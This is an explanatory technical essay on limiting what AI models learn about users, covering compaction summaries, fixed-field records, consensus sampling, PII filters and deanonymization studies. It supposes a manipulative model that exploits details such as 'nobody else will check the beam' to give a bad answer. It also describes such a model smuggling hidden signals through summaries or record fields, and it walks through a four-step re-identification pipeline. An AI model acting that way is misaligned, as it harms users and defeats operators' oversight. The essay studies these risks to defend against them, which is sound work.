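In a 50,000-token conversation truncated to the latest 2,000 tokens, the model never has more than 33,200 bits of text in its window, at 16.6 bits per token, but it reads up to 830,000 bits over the whole conversation. Each answer can use whatever was in the window at the time. If the engineer in Leeds mentions in the second turn that nobody else will check the beam, a manipulative model can give its bad answer then, and deleting the remark before the third turn doesn't withdraw that answer.

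Truncation can keep a model from combining facts that appear far apart in a conversation. Suppose a user mentions sharing a birthday with their boss, and gives the boss's birthday 10,000 tokens later. If the window holds 2,000 tokens, the model never reads the two remarks together, and it can combine them only if its own answers or the user's later messages repeat the first.

To limit the total, an operator has to count every token about the user that the model has read during the episode, including those the software has since deleted. When the count reaches the budget, the episode has to end, and the next one has to start without the old answers.

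## Summaries and compressed memory

A system that deletes old text will eventually delete something its task needs. Most products therefore have a model summarise the old text first, then put the summary at the start of the next context window. Engineers call this compaction. It lets a system with a limited window work for days, but it also keeps facts about the user after truncation would have removed them.

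### Compaction in current products

Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, described how the company's service summarised long conversations as of May 2026. When a conversation passes a token threshold, 150,000 by default, the model summarises everything so far and the service stores the summary in a marked block. On later requests the service drops all messages before that block, so the model reads only the summary and what came after it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, a newer page, also describes options for developers to choose when to summarise and to keep the last few turns word for word.

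Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all summarise by default, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Such agents often keep the full transcript in storage, but they build each new summary on the last one because starting again is slow and expensive (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). In that paper's example, turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs $13 and takes about 26 minutes. A remark in the first summary can therefore pass from summary to summary until the task ends.

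The instructions for these summaries encourage the model to include facts about the user. Anthropic's default prompt in May called for "anything that would be helpful". The Codex prompt, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), calls for "important context, constraints, or user preferences". Oracle's *Using Short-Term Memory Compaction for Conversations* illustrates its feature with a user planning a team trip who wants outdoor activities, a moderate budget and vegetarian food.

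Some tools shorten the context without summarising the user's messages, so they do little to limit what the model knows about the user. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that clears old tool results. *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes documentation for a method that keeps every user message verbatim and compresses only the model's messages and the tool results.

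In that method, the compressed part is a single encrypted item. OpenAI describes such items in its current guide as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". An operator can read an ordinary summary to check for personal details, but can't do that with an encrypted item.

Memory files do between episodes what these summaries do within one.

### A 4,000-token chat and a 200-token summary

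Suppose the engineer in Leeds has a long chat about the beam with a model whose window holds 4,000 tokens. The personal details all come in the first few messages. When the window fills, the model writes a 200-token summary that includes these lines:

> The user is checking a 457 x 191 x 82 UB in S355, with a 9.2 m span restrained at midspan, for a primary school in Leeds. The user is the only engineer in the office this week, so no colleague can review the result. The user needs a final figure by Friday.

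The second sentence is useful in a summary because it helps predict what the engineer will ask for next, such as an extra check, and rules out the suggestion to ask a colleague. The table shows how much each detail reveals, using invented figures for how common that detail is among the tool's users.

| Detail | Share of users | Surprisal | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office is in Leeds | 1 in 64 | 6 bits | Yes |
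| Job is for a primary school | 1 in 32 | 5 bits | Yes |
| Nobody else will check the work | 1 in 20 | 4.3 bits | Yes |
| Writer feels nervous | 1 in 8 | 3 bits | No |
| Work is due on Friday | 1 in 4 | 2 bits | Yes |

If the details are independent, the chat contains 20.3 bits about the engineer and the summary keeps 17.3 of them. The summary is 95% shorter than the chat but loses only 15% of the information about the engineer, so each token carries on average about 17 times as much of it. If the software had instead kept only the last 200 tokens, it would have removed all five details unless someone had repeated them.

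The summary can't contain more information about the engineer than the chat did, because of the data-processing inequality. It removes some clues, since the model writes in its own words and leaves out the apology and the "tbh". But the remaining facts can be enough to identify someone. Lermen and colleagues had a model condense people's forum posts into profiles, and an agent with web search then used the profiles to name 226 of 338 people.

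### What summaries keep and what they lose

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of storing past chats: the user's messages in full, a list of key personal facts, and one sentence per session. They asked Gemma 3 12B questions whose answers depended on what the user had said. Its accuracy was 57% with the full messages, 52% with the key facts and 50% with the single sentences. The list was designed to keep personal facts, so its result is unsurprising, but the single sentences did almost as well.

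They also planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in the chats and tried to make the model reveal them. Each code carries about 32 bits. The model revealed 73% of the codes from the full messages, 29% from the key facts and 27% from the single sentences.

This is a good result for an operator worried about stolen passwords. It helps much less against a manipulative model, because random codes are of little use for manipulating a user.

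Summaries can also lose details that a technical task needs. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that compaction tends to discard exact values and exceptions first and keep the general pattern. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's compaction service. They gave it a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether particular items were on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing. A summary of the engineer's chat could therefore omit one of the loads on the beam and still record that nobody will check the answer.

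Asking for shorter summaries may not much reduce the information they carry. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) estimated the mutual information between documents and model-written summaries of them. The estimate hardly changed when they asked for three sentences instead of nine. The model's size mattered more. In one model family, summaries from a 7-billion-parameter model were 4.6 times as concise as those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and carried 5.5 times as many bits per token.

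The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of documents in the comparison. On a set of synthetic patient records, the largest models in two families roughly reached that limit, so a summary was usually enough to identify its source document. If an operator sets a 200-token limit by testing today's summariser, the next one may therefore fit more about the user into the same space.

### Text packed into vectors

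Software can also compress text into vectors, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally in place of tokens. One vector takes up as much of the context as one token but can hold far more text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers kept a language model fixed and adjusted the numbers in a vector until the model, given that vector, reproduced a chosen text. In the best case, a single vector encoded 1,568 tokens. A small model, Llama 3.2 1B, could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

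In theory, a vector could hold even more. Each vector in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 32,768 bits, enough for about 1,931 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. The 16 vectors held 448 tokens each, less than a quarter of that. At the best rate in the experiment, three vectors could hold the engineer's whole 4,000-token chat, and a context budget that counts each vector as one token would count the chat as three tokens.

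A model that can recite a text from a vector may still be unable to use that text. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up, found that these vectors reduce the model's ability on other tasks, which is evidence against the idea that they encode the text's meaning. It also found that their capacity depends on the model that reconstructs the text. These findings make vectors less attractive as a working memory at present, but an operator still can't treat them as anonymous. Earlier studies cited in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that even sentence embeddings, vectors that software uses to search text by meaning, reveal sensitive attributes of what they encode.

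Developers have also begun to train models to compact their own context. *Trained Agentic Context Management* gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, as an example. Training that rewards a model for doing well after compaction also rewards it for keeping anything that helps later, even if a person wouldn't count it as part of the task. That would often include how the user tends to react.

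### Telling the model to leave things out

Anthropic lets developers replace its default prompt, so an operator could tell the model to omit everything about the user. Even if the model mentions none of it, the information it has about the user can still affect what it writes.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The 15 secret words included "violin", "patience" and "invoice". A second model then had to pick which of two stories, written by the first model with different secrets, went with a given word. Holtzman and West ran about 420 of these tests for each of seven models, showing each pair in both orders so that a preference for the first story couldn't affect the result. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

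None of the stories contained its secret word, but the guesser picked the right story in 79% of tests for Llama 4, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4. One story with the secret "lighthouse" described an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Moving the secret from the operator's instructions to the user's message raised the figure for DeepSeek V3.2 from 78% to 94%.

When told more strongly to avoid anything associated with the word, most models strayed so far from it that the guesser picked the wrong story. For GPT-5.4, the guesser was right in only 9% of tests, so reversing its choices would have given the right answer in 91%.

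Short jokes leaked nothing measurable, with results between 46% and 55%. Models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was, and Opus used one joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Five-paragraph essays also stayed near 50% for every model except Llama 4. Leakage seems to require a text with many choices that the secret can influence, such as setting and plot.

Fairoze and colleagues found similar leaks when the secrets were numbers. They told eight models to protect a random number and then made ordinary requests, such as for a list of numbers of the same length. All eight refused to reveal the secret when asked directly. For each model and length, the researchers generated 1,000 secrets, collected the model's answers, and trained small decoders to infer the secrets from those answers. With two-digit secrets, the best decoders recovered all of Claude Opus 4.6's and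 Gemini 3.1 Pro's secrets. With four digits, they recovered 82% of Opus's secrets. A blind guess would succeed once in 10,000 tries, so the min-entropy leakage was about 13 bits.

The leak apparently occurs because a model avoids writing the number it is protecting, and the decoder can infer the number from its absence. When the context contained several numbers, the decoder could recover only the protected one. More emphatic instructions increased the leakage for some models. For Opus, the decoder got about 5% of digits right under a one-line instruction, below the 10% expected by chance, and 64% under a long confidentiality policy. Gemini leaked heavily under every wording, while two of the eight models never leaked more than chance when the secrets had four or more digits.

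In another experiment, Opus did routine tasks with a random selection of facts like those in a user's memory file, such as a health condition or a financial event, in its context. A classifier trained on the outputs predicted whether a particular fact had been present. It flagged the fact in 64% of cases where it was present and 32% of cases where it was absent. A language model that only looked for the fact in the text flagged it in 8% and 2% of cases, respectively. This is a weak signal from a single user's profile, but it shows that checking a summary for personal details won't catch everything.

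Neither study tested a model passing facts to its own next context window. The model reading the summary there usually has no trained decoder, so it would probably miss many of the signals that Fairoze and colleagues found. A factual summary also gives a model fewer open choices than a story does. But a model trained to compact its own context could learn to leave such signals and read them. An instruction to omit personal facts is still worth giving because it removes the most obvious ones, but an operator can't use it to calculate a limit on how much gets through.

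### A record with a few fixed fields

An operator can set a firm limit by replacing the free-text summary with a record of a few fields, each with a fixed list of values. For the beam, the record might contain one of 128 steel sections (7 bits), one of four steel grades (2 bits), a span in steps of 0.1 m up to 25.6 m (8 bits), one of four kinds of restraint (2 bits), one of eight stages of the calculation (3 bits) and one of four results so far (2 bits).

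The whole record can therefore carry at most 24 bits, about the user or anything else. A 200-token summary can carry up to 3,320 bits, at 16.6 bits per token. The 24-bit limit doesn't depend on statistics about users, and it holds even if the model uses the record to pass hidden information.

The model could still use the fields as a code. For example, it could record the span as 9.3 m instead of 9.2 m to signal that nobody will check the work. Software can prevent this by copying the four facts about the beam from the user's input, so that the model fills in only the stage and the result. If the beam stays the same, each new record then adds at most 5 bits, and ten successive records could carry at most 24 + 9 × 5 = 69 bits.

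Even five bits are enough to record that the engineer is working alone. The software would need to check the calculation itself to catch a false "result" or "stage", and it can do that only for some tasks.

Such a record also limits what the system can do. *KVMem* (2026) argues that if two different histories produce the same compact record, the model can't distinguish them afterwards, so it must fail whenever a later step depends on the difference. A designer therefore has to predict which details will matter. If the engineer mentioned a second load on the beam and the record has no field for it, the model will calculate the wrong answer in the next window.

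Tirmazi and colleagues proved how large a record must be for a given set of possible questions and a given error rate. They treat compaction as a game in which one player sees the history and sends a single message to a second player, who then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The smallest record that works is the shortest message that lets the second player succeed. Suppose an agent has reviewed 1,000 drawings and must later be able to say whether it approved any given drawing. There are 2^1,000 possible sets of approvals, so a record that always gives the right answer needs 1,000 bits. An operator can't make the record smaller without accepting errors, and a dishonest model could use the same 1,000 bits to describe the user.

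### A summariser that sees only the task

A separate model can instead write the summary from the current state of the task, without seeing the conversation. For a structural calculation, it might read the beam's dimensions, the formulas and the results so far. Because the model never reads about the maternity leave, it can't disclose it and doesn't have to avoid mentioning it.

Someone or something still has to separate the task from the conversation. If a model does this after reading the whole chat, its choices about what to pass on can leak information, as a summary can. Ordinary software can do it only where the task already has its own structure, as a spreadsheet or a folder of code does.

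Even then, the first model may have written parts of those files after reading the user's messages. A comment such as "simplified because the user is new to this" would reach the summariser along with the code. The model's choice of method might also reveal something, for instance if it used a cruder formula because the engineer was in a hurry. Software can delete comments, but removing the effect of such choices would require redoing the work.

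Some facts about the user also belong to the task. If the engineer says the client will accept only sections already in stock in Leeds, the next window must include which sections those are. The operator could carry over a list of permitted sections without the reason, but it would have to add a field for the list in advance.

After compaction, a fact deleted from the original text can remain in the summaries. In a test of 50 chat histories, Chen and colleagues deleted the original text containing a planted code but left the summaries alone. The model could still reveal the code from a summary in about 20% of cases. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned text, or deleting or redacting the copies, reduced this to zero. An operator who lets users delete a remark therefore has to track every summary and memory file based on it.

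### Comparing a summary with an ignorant baseline

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, proved a limit that applies to free text too. It compares a model that knows some message with a baseline that doesn't. Let q(y) be the probability that the informed model writes the text y, and p(y) the probability that the baseline writes it. If

q(y) ≤ R × p(y)

for every possible text and every possible message, then the text carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits of mutual information about the message.

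If R = 1,023 and the baseline would write a particular summary one time in a million, the informed model may write it at most 1,023 times in a million, whatever it has learned about the user. The summary then carries at most log₂(1,024) = 10 bits about the user.

The proof compares how well two observers can predict the summary, one who knows the facts about the user and one who uses the baseline. The condition limits the first observer's advantage on any text to log₂(R + 1) bits, and the mutual information can't exceed the average advantage. The formula adds 1 to R because the system may refuse to write anything, and a refusal can also carry information.

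Their consensus sampling algorithm enforces the condition. To apply it to compaction, a developer could give one model the whole chat and another only the state of the task. The software picks one of the models at random to write a candidate summary, then calculates each model's probability of writing that summary. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the smaller of these two probabilities divided by their average. If it has accepted nothing after R tries, it returns no summary. A candidate that the model with the whole chat would write one time in 1,000, and the other model one time in a million, has a 0.2% chance of being accepted.

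The condition is hard to meet for long texts because small differences in probability multiply across tokens. Over 200 tokens, a factor of 1,023 means the informed model's probability for its own wording can be only about 3.5% higher per token, on average, than the baseline's. Harmless preferences, such as writing "beam" instead of "girder", count against this limit just as facts about the user do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even benign language models may overlap very little on long texts. If one candidate in 1,000 passes, 1,023 tries produce no summary 36% of the time, and if one in 100,000 passes, this rises to 99%.

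The baseline also needs enough information about the task. If it isn't given the beam's dimensions, it would almost never produce them, so the algorithm would reject every useful summary. If it is given the dimensions, the baseline varies from user to user, and the simple bound on mutual information no longer holds. For this case, Kalai and colleagues prove a similar bound on maximal leakage. This bound limits only what the summary reveals beyond what the baseline's own text would reveal, so the British beam size would not count towards the 10 bits.

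The bound applies to each summary separately, so ten summaries could carry up to 100 bits. Lowering R to 1 would still allow 1 bit per summary, because the system could write a summary if someone will check the engineer's work and refuse otherwise.

Kalai and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial distributions and on images. In the image test, the pictures from one of three sources contained a hidden credit card number. The algorithm never returned one of those pictures in 30 trials, and with R = 4 it always returned a picture. Kalai and colleagues expect models to overlap more on short, tightly specified outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas, than on free text. A developer could therefore use a fixed record and apply the method only to the fields that software can't copy or check.

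## Removing identifying content

A filter can remove personal details before the model reads a request, so they never enter its context, cache or summaries. The usual pipeline finds the details, replaces each one, keeps the originals in a table the model can't read, and puts them back into the answer.

Suppose the engineer in Leeds also wants a short note to the client, Dana Whitlock. The filter changes the name to PERSON_1 and records the pair in its table. The model writes "Dear PERSON_1, the beam over the entrance is adequate" without learning who the client is, and the software restores the name before the engineer reads the note.

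### Redaction, abstraction and substitution

Redaction puts a placeholder where the detail was, abstraction puts something vaguer, and substitution puts a false detail of the same kind.

| Original | Redaction | Abstraction | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Whitlock | PERSON_1 | the client | Carol Brent |
| Leeds | CITY_1 | a British city | Norwich |
| Friday | DATE_1 | within a week | Tuesday |
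| my boss is on maternity leave | REMARK_1 | a colleague is away | my boss is in today |

Redaction is the easiest to reverse, because the software can search the answer for the exact placeholder. But a placeholder reveals to the model that the user has hidden something, and usually what kind of thing. Abstraction keeps facts that the task may need, such as which country's building rules apply, but it reveals part of the original. It is also hard to reverse, since an answer may contain "the client" in places where the name wouldn't fit.

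Text still reads naturally when a false detail replaces a real one. False names also give some cover to any real name the filter missed, because it looks no different from them. But the answer may be wrong if the task depends on the detail, as a wind-load calculation depends on the city. Restoring the original is also harder, because the model may shorten a substitute such as "Carol Brent" to "Ms Brent".

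The model's tools must not have access to the table of originals. If an agent can open the engineer's e-mail, it will find the name Dana Whitlock there, so the filter has to process tool results as well as requests. The software should also choose new placeholders or substitutes for every episode, because an engineer whose client is always "Carol Brent" is as easy to link across episodes as one who uses the client's real name.

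Whatever strips the text has to read the original first, so stripping is pointless if the restricted model does it. *SurrogateShield* (2026) strips text on the user's own device and points out that cloud detection services require users to send them the text that needs protecting.

### What detectors miss

Presidio, a widely used free tool from Microsoft, combines fixed patterns, such as the layout of a card number, with a small model that tags names and places. Newer detectors use a language model throughout. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough for a laptop, gives every token one of 33 labels, according to its model card (OpenAI, 2026). One label means "not personal". The other 32 are divided equally among eight categories, such as names, addresses and passwords, and mark the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or a detail one token long. A second step picks the most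 plausible sequence of labels as a whole, so that a detail can't end before it begins. The detector can't write text, so it has little opportunity to manipulate the user.

A detector's recall is the share of personal details in a text that it finds. OpenAI reports 98% recall for Privacy Filter on a large synthetic benchmark. In further tests on simple sentences, recall was 86% when the text first named the type of detail, as in "my home landline number", and 58% without this cue. For phone numbers, recall fell from 92% with the cue to 32% without it. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports 63% recall for the same model on 100 synthetic examples, where it missed non-English addresses most often.

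Benchmarks also differ in what they require a detector to find, for example whether a business phone number counts. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) relabelled a popular benchmark under their own definitions and dropped most of the original labels in five categories, including passport numbers. Many of those labels marked a string of digits in a sentence that didn't indicate what the digits were.

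Older tools do best on details with a fixed format. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that, on 1,773 documents, Presidio caught 97% of US Social Security numbers, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that, on unfamiliar text, recall of fixed-format details held up, but recall of place names collapsed for every tool tested.

Presidio does much worse on details that depend on meaning. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on synthetic texts in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, including health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, compared with 57% for Privacy Filter and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith", compared with 84% for Claude.

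A filter that misses only a small share of identifying details can still let one through in many requests. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) gives a recall of about 95% as the practical standard for medical notes. If a request contains ten identifying details and the filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, at least one gets through in about 40% of such requests.

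Technical text also causes the opposite error, in which a filter redacts something that identifies no one. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 tutoring sessions that a company had redacted with Presidio. The company couldn't share the original text, so Zhou and colleagues inferred it from context. About 65% of the redacted messages contained a false redaction. In one, Presidio had apparently mistaken the digits after a decimal point for a driving licence number. It had also missed names in 159 messages, and simulated examples suggest that it can miss a name simply because it is in lowercase, as in "hey olivia". Presidio scored 0.38 on F1, which combines misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. A language model given information about which passages were mathematical scored 0.82.

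Even a perfect detector would find little to remove from the engineer's original message, which contains no name, number or street address that belongs to a person. Privacy Filter might remove "Leeds" and leave the rest, including the boss's absence, which none of its eight categories covers.

### Guessing and rewriting in turns

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a clue that no list of categories would catch. Someone wrote online about walking over to see the "left shark thing" live after their exams. The phrase refers to the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer lived in Glendale.

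Their method, adversarial anonymization, uses one language model to find such clues and another to remove them. The operator first lists the attributes to protect. In each round, the first model reads the current text, guesses every attribute on the list, and gives its reasons. The second model receives the guesses and rewrites the passages that led to them. The new text then goes back to the first model without the earlier versions. The process stops when the first model can no longer guess anything on the list, or after a fixed number of rounds.

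With the engineer's message, the first model might first guess that the user works in Leeds and that nobody will check the result. The second would delete the opening and the remark about the boss. In the next round, the first model might guess from "Does that look right?" that the user is inexperienced, and from the beam size that the user is in Britain. The second could rephrase the question, but it would have to keep the beam size. If "country" is on the list, the first model will keep guessing it correctly, and the process will end only when it reaches the limit on rounds.

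Staab and colleagues tested the method on comments by 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 then tried to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income.

| Text that GPT-4 read | Correct inferences |
|---|---|
| Original comments | 86.7% |
| After Azure's detector | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of guessing and rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

Without the guesses, the same rewriting model achieved less in five rounds than it did in two with them. The method worked far better on narrow facts than on broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still named the right country 46.1% of the time but the right city only 1.3%. Some of its remaining correct answers probably reflect what is common among Reddit users rather than anything left in the text. For example, GPT-4 could still guess from a comment about lipstick that a writer was a woman, after the rewriter had removed every direct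 reference to her sex.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymization tools on synthetic texts based on US census records. It counted a person as re-identified if a name or similar identifier survived, or if fewer than five Americans were likely to share the remaining details. The risk was 44% when the texts gave details in standard form and 69% when the forms were unusual. The study deliberately used people with rare details, so ordinary users would be safer. Guessing and rewriting reduced the risk drastically when the list matched what was in the text, and by less when the list was generic.

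The eight attributes in the Reddit test don't include whether a user is nervous, in a hurry or working unchecked, so the operator of a technical system would have to add these.

A wrong guess can also lead the second model to rewrite harmless text to prevent that guess. *GuardianAgent* (2026) therefore accepts a guess only if it shares a word with the original text. This avoids needless edits but would reject "Glendale", because that word isn't in the shark comment. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) instead adds a third model that judges each proposed change and stops the process when none is worth making. To keep the raw text on the user's side, *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains one small local model to do both the guessing and the rewriting.

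Staab and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model, or one with more background knowledge, may succeed on text where their guessing model fails. Web search gives a model a great deal of background knowledge.

### Naming people from their interviews

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 scientists, after redacting some details. Within weeks, Li had matched 6 of the 24 scientists who mentioned published work to specific publications, at a cost of less than 50 cents per attempt (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, 2026). Lermen and colleagues then gave a search agent profiles of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these correct and found that the interviews contradicted the other two.

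Nobody outside Anthropic has the real names, so both counts rest on human judgement. Both also leave out the scientists who said too little about their research. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews, only 43 matches, or 3.4%, passed their repeated checks.

Wen and Li avoid this problem with AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews, because they know whom each one describes. They drew the people from a Reddit forum where guests introduce themselves and answer questions, removed all personal names from the interviews, and told 15 combinations of models and settings to identify the speakers. The best five, all with web search, identified 47 to 48% of the speakers. Three open models identified 15 to 28% without search.

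Wen and Li tested defences on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 configurations had already identified. The table shows the average success rate of the 12 configurations.

| Change to the interview | Average success | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar items | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Presidio, then paraphrase | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| A trained model picks passages to redact | 35.1% | 2.64% |
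| False attributes replace true ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

After Presidio masked the interviews, at least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Most of the evidence was in ordinary phrases with few names to mask, such as a job description combined with a project and a number of years. Adding false attributes halved the average identification rate but stopped every configuration in only 44 of the 143 interviews. Several models treated the false details as transcription errors because they contradicted the rest of the interview.

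These figures overstate the danger to an ordinary user. The speakers had all promoted themselves in public, many as journalists, film-makers or company founders, and their interviews drew on web pages about them. The sample of 143 also left out every interview on which all 12 configurations had failed.

The models were also told to identify someone, which a technical assistant normally isn't. But *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes link scattered clues to real people even during harmless tasks, although they do it more often when asked. An instruction to respect privacy doesn't reliably keep a person's name from reaching the model either. When Wen and Li added one, average success fell to 21.6%, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its search had already returned it.

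More careful rewriting can do much better than masking. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, worked with 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had identified. Their method, AURA, first has a model with web search list the details that could identify this particular speaker, beyond the eight standard attributes. It masks the passages that reveal them, writes several sets of replacements, and keeps the version that gives away least. Three search agents tried to identify the speakers again:

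| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 |
| Guessing and rewriting (Staab and colleagues) | 10 to 12 |
| AURA | 0 to 7 |

By the paper's own measure, AURA kept 72 to 76% of the information that a researcher would want from the interviews. That might be enough for someone studying attitudes to AI, but an engineer asking for a beam calculation would get the wrong answer if a quarter of the facts were missing.

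### Matching against a list of candidates

Lermen and colleagues also built a method for attacking many accounts at once. The experiments with Hacker News accounts and film forums described earlier are versions of it, and it has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model condenses each person's posts into a profile of jobs, interests, places and other clues.
2. **Search.** Software turns every profile into a vector and finds the candidates nearest to the target, 100 of them in the Hacker News test.
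3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks the likeliest of these candidates, and a stronger one compares that candidate with the target in detail.
4. **Calibrate.** The model states its confidence, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen threshold.

A higher threshold yields fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct. In the Hacker News test, the method found 45.1% of the targets when 99% of its answers had to be right. The first two steps alone found 4.4%, so most of the matches came from having a model compare candidates.

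In another test, Lermen and colleagues split the comment history of each of 5,000 Reddit users into two parts at least a year apart and hid the matching parts among 10,000 candidates. The method matched about a third of the pairs at 99% precision. Two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone keeps apart on purpose. As in the Hacker News test, every target had a match. When Lermen and colleagues calculated the results for a case where only one Reddit target in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the method still found about 9% of those matches at 90% precision. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, but longer reasoning improved their results on the harder tasks, which suggests they weren't relying only on memorized posts.

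A model answering a single request has no list of 10,000 candidates to compare unless a tool gives it one. The results therefore apply more to what an operator or a thief could do with logged requests than to what the model could do within an episode.

### Recognition from memory

A model without web access can't look people up, but it can still recognise someone it read about in training. Wen and Li distinguished recognition from lookup by checking whether a model used the speaker's name in a search before any result had contained it. Two of the strongest open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, did this in nearly half of the interviews where they identified the speaker. When Wen and Li reran those interviews without search, the models still named about 80% of the speakers. In interviews where the name had first appeared in a search result, they named only 25% and 18% of the speakers without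 search.

It is unclear how well masking works against a sealed model. Wen and Li tested masking on only one, GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and weaker model whose success rate fell from 11.2% to 5.6% of the 143 interviews. They didn't test it on the three models that had named 15 to 28% of all speakers from memory.

Academics appear in the training data, but most engineers barely do. Across the 15 configurations in AgentDoxx, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors on average, but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li attribute the difference to publication records, which tie a professor to a narrow subject, whereas an actor shares each credit with a large cast.

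### Problems that identify their authors

Li's attack on the scientists relied mainly on their research projects. Li calls these "technically effective quasi-identifiers", because a specialised method applied to an unusual question may match only one paper. Some matches were theses, which have a single author. In a seventh case, which Li did not count as a success, the project was apparently still under review, but the search found earlier papers with a similar approach by largely the same people.

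Many journals and conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but the rest of a paper can still identify who wrote it. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review* (2022), Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues trained a neural network on the text of papers and the names in their bibliographies. It attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in collections with up to 2,000 authors.

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a language model only a paper's title and abstract and had it rank five candidate authors from the same field. The papers were published after the model's training ended, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. It ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. That is a min-entropy leakage of about 1.1 bits from one paragraph, in addition to what the paragraph reveals about the field. Human researchers scored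 11%, which is below chance, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks. Writing style may also have helped the model, since Gloire and Mitra didn't rewrite the abstracts.

A technical assistant faces the same difficulty. Suppose a mathematician asks whether a certain bound holds for a family of graphs that only a dozen people study. A filter can delete the mathematician's name, university and conference deadline, but it has to keep the bound and the family of graphs because the model needs them to answer. Those details narrow 8 billion people to 12, which provides about 29 of the 33 bits needed to identify one person. If the filter replaces them with "a bound on some graphs", the model can't answer the question.

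By contrast, thousands of people could have sent the engineer's beam calculation. Removing identifying content therefore protects users best on routine work and worst on original research, where a powerful technical system would be most valuable. The mathematician could rename the variables, or split the proof into standard steps and send each in a separate, unlinkable episode, but the step that makes the problem new would probably still be recognisable.

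The developer of a sealed system can also remove authors' names, acknowledgements and citations from the papers used to train it. The model might still connect the mathematician's question to earlier work on the same graphs and learn from that work how its author reasons, but it would not have the author's name. Li warns that the risk to the interviewed scientists will grow as their unfinished projects appear in print. With a sealed model, that risk grows only when the developer trains a new version on the newer papers.

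## Removing writing style

The wording of a request can identify its writer even after a filter has removed every name and place. Most rewriting either leaves some of the writer's style in place or changes what the text means, although style should be easier to remove than details such as a beam's dimensions, since wording rarely affects the answer to a technical question.

### What stylometry measures

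Classical stylometry counts choices that writers make without thinking. Function words such as "the", "but" and "of" are especially useful, because people need them on every subject and use them at different rates. Programs also measure sentence length and count punctuation marks and character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. Three-character runs can show that someone writes "ise" instead of "ize", or leaves out the space after a comma. To find an author, a program compares these measurements for the unsigned text with those for samples of each candidate's writing, then ranks the candidates by similarity.

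Newer programs learn which features matter and turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers. One example is LUAR, the neural network that Bao and Carpuat used to match Reddit comments. In *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) plotted texts by several authors using two kinds of embedding. Texts by different authors overlapped in the kind designed to capture meaning, but each author's texts formed a clear cluster in the kind trained to tell authors apart. The researchers also point out that people with unusual styles are the most exposed, because their texts lie far from everyone else's.

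These programs need a sample of each candidate's writing. A large language model may already have learned from one in training.

### Naming authors from unpublished text

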